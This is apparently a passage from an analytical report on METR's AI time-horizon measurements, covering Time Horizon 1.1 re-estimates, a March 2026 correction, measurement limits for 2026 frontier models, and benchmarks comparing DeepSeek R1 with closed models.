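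METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the original series. The changes went in opposite directions for old and recent models:

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
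| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance, and a smaller share to the new software. The new estimates mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, but they make progress since 2024 look faster, with a doubling time of 89 days instead of 109.

The early values for V3 and R1 are comparable only with other values from Time Horizon 1.0. On that scale, GPT-5's horizon was about five times as long as R1's. Comparing R1's 27 minutes with GPT-5's new estimate of 214 minutes would make GPT-5's horizon seem about eight times as long, although nobody had retested R1. The two scales are easy to confuse, and an explanatory note on METR's own tracker still gives GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, close to the original estimate.

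The re-estimated models give a rough idea of where the DeepSeek models might fall on the new scale. When METR compared the two kinds of software directly, it measured GPT-4o's horizon at 5 minutes on the new tasks, down from 9.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 57 minutes, almost unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, R1's original horizon lies about 60% of the way from GPT-4o's to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. If R1 kept that relative position, its new horizon would be about 21 minutes, and the same calculation gives about 13 minutes for V3. These figures are interpolations, not measurements, and the uneven changes for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that individual models can differ widely from a smooth pattern.

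One website that collects METR's results lists R1 under Time Horizon 1.1, which appears to be a labelling mistake. When METR tested alternative curves in March 2026, it showed results for all 20 models in that series, and none were Chinese. The three models METR added to the tracker over the next two months were American.

The website has the same error for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also missing from METR's 20 models. A forum user, tdko, reported METR's 39-minute result for that model and compared it with about 90 minutes for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. The o3 and Opus 4 figures are close to the original estimates of 94 and 86 minutes, and well below the new ones of 121 and 101.

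METR says it left some models out of the new series because they were no longer available, needed major changes to their scaffolds, or had been so far behind the best models at release that they were unlikely to affect the trend. It doesn't say which reason applied to R1 or V3. Availability is unlikely to have been the obstacle, because their weights are public. METR had to test o1-preview and an early GPT-4 on the new tasks with its old software before OpenAI withdrew them, but it could still run the original R1 on the new suite.

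### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR removed the penalty that had made its curves too flat. The effect on a model's 50% horizon depends on where that horizon falls in the range of task lengths.

A flattened curve still has to match the model's overall results, so it tends to pivot around a point in the middle of the data. Suppose this point is a task length of 30 minutes and the slope is 5% too low. A true horizon of 12 hours would then be estimated at just over 14 hours, and one of 4 minutes at about 3.6 minutes. A horizon of 27 minutes would hardly change, because it is close to the pivot. These values for the pivot and slope are assumptions, but the result matches the pattern METR describes.

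V3 and R1 were probably close enough to the middle that the error in their published horizons is small. A comparison of R1 with a 2026 model should still use the corrected value for the newer model.

The penalty also shortened 80% horizons for models of every strength, and METR notes that the effect was larger for earlier models. Kimi K2 Thinking's reported 80% horizon of 15 minutes is therefore probably too low, even if its 50% horizon is about right.

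### The best models of 2026

On 8 May 2026, less than sixteen months after R1's release, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Sixteen hours is about 36 times R1's original horizon, but the ratio is only a rough comparison because the two values come from different scales and the newer one is a lower limit. Kwa and colleagues associate a time horizon of one month with possible catastrophic harm. R1's original horizon was between eight and nine doublings short of one month, while 16 hours is at most three and a half doublings short.

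METR can't measure such models precisely because it has too few tasks that they fail, and it needs those to set an upper bound on its estimates. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. METR has timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the length of the other 26.

The problem was already serious for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. He writes that it is unclear whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

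Errors in the task lengths add to the uncertainty. The longest recorded lengths are more likely to be overestimates, since overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. METR tried to correct for this by adding more random error to the lengths, measuring how the horizons changed and projecting the trend back to zero error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. When METR also left out the tasks with public solutions, the horizon fell to 5 hours 20 minutes.

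METR does not consider these adjustments conclusive. But even the lowest of those figures is about 12 times R1's original horizon, so the best models had moved far ahead of R1 with or without the adjustments. METR also found that errors in task length made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. R1 was not in that analysis, but its horizon is in one respect easier to measure than those of the best models of 2026, because many of the tasks are shorter than it and many are longer.

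METR has since changed its tests again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

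Open-ended tasks like these test abilities that the automatically scored tasks of early 2025 mostly did not. They also make it harder to compare later time horizons with R1's, because a suite with many such tasks would test different abilities as well as longer work.

### Other evidence on R1's distance from closed models

WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, is the nearest substitute here for the missing RE-Bench results. Each of its 19 tasks requires a model to understand a dataset and write a Python program that learns from it. A model gets five tries per run, and its score for the run is the accuracy of its best try. The benchmark averages these scores, typically over five runs per task.

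On this benchmark, o1-preview was far ahead of earlier models, including the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model, but it did not catch up with the closed ones. Its May 2025 update was better but still behind o1. By the summer, new models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai roughly matched DeepSeek's, but none was much better.

WeirdML's order differs from METR's only in where it places the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a longer horizon than o1-preview on METR's tasks and about the same horizon as R1. Reasoning training seems to have helped more with WeirdML's self-contained programs than with long sequences of actions on a computer. But R1 did worse than o1 on both tests. A model needs much less help from a scaffold to write a single program than to work as an agent, so R1's scaffold is less likely to be the only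 reason it trailed o1 on METR's tasks.

In 2026 WeirdML's developers compared open-weight and closed models more broadly, using about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. They divided the scores on each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points. For each step, they measured the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. For example, o1-preview reached several steps in September 2024 that R1 reached in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

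In a later analysis, open models' lag was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. By 2026, they were about four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are secret. Restricting the analysis to Chinese models made little difference for the period since mid-2024.

This result is compatible with WeirdML, where R1 never caught up with o1, because the method assigns each gap to the date when an open model closes it. A score that o1 had reached and R1 had not is therefore absent from the January 2025 figure, and is counted only when a later open model reaches it. The result shows that R1 quickly matched much of what o1-preview had achieved, but not how much of o1's lead remained.

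The difference between public and private benchmark results has at least two possible causes. Developers of open models may have trained on public questions or close imitations of them, which would make those models look better than they are. METR and others also run private tests through outside providers, and faults at those providers may have made open models look worse.

The study's 17 benchmarks include METR's time horizons and WeirdML, so the study is not fully independent confirmation of either. It also required many judgements about whether an untested model would have reached a score earlier. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made most of these judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them.

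Epoch AI measured the average seven-month lag for Chinese models using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. R1's lag of three to four months on METR's tasks is at or just below the shortest lag Epoch AI found, while Kimi K2 Thinking's is close to the average. An average over several years can't show whether the gap has recently grown or shrunk.

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at the level of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it estimated for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. These figures cover only cybersecurity tasks, which are one part of what METR tests. The 2025 estimate agrees with Kimi K2 Thinking's position on METR's scale, but the more recent narrowing is contrary to the trend in the 17 benchmarks.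 Open models may be catching up faster in cybersecurity than elsewhere, or the two methods may give different results for the same new models.
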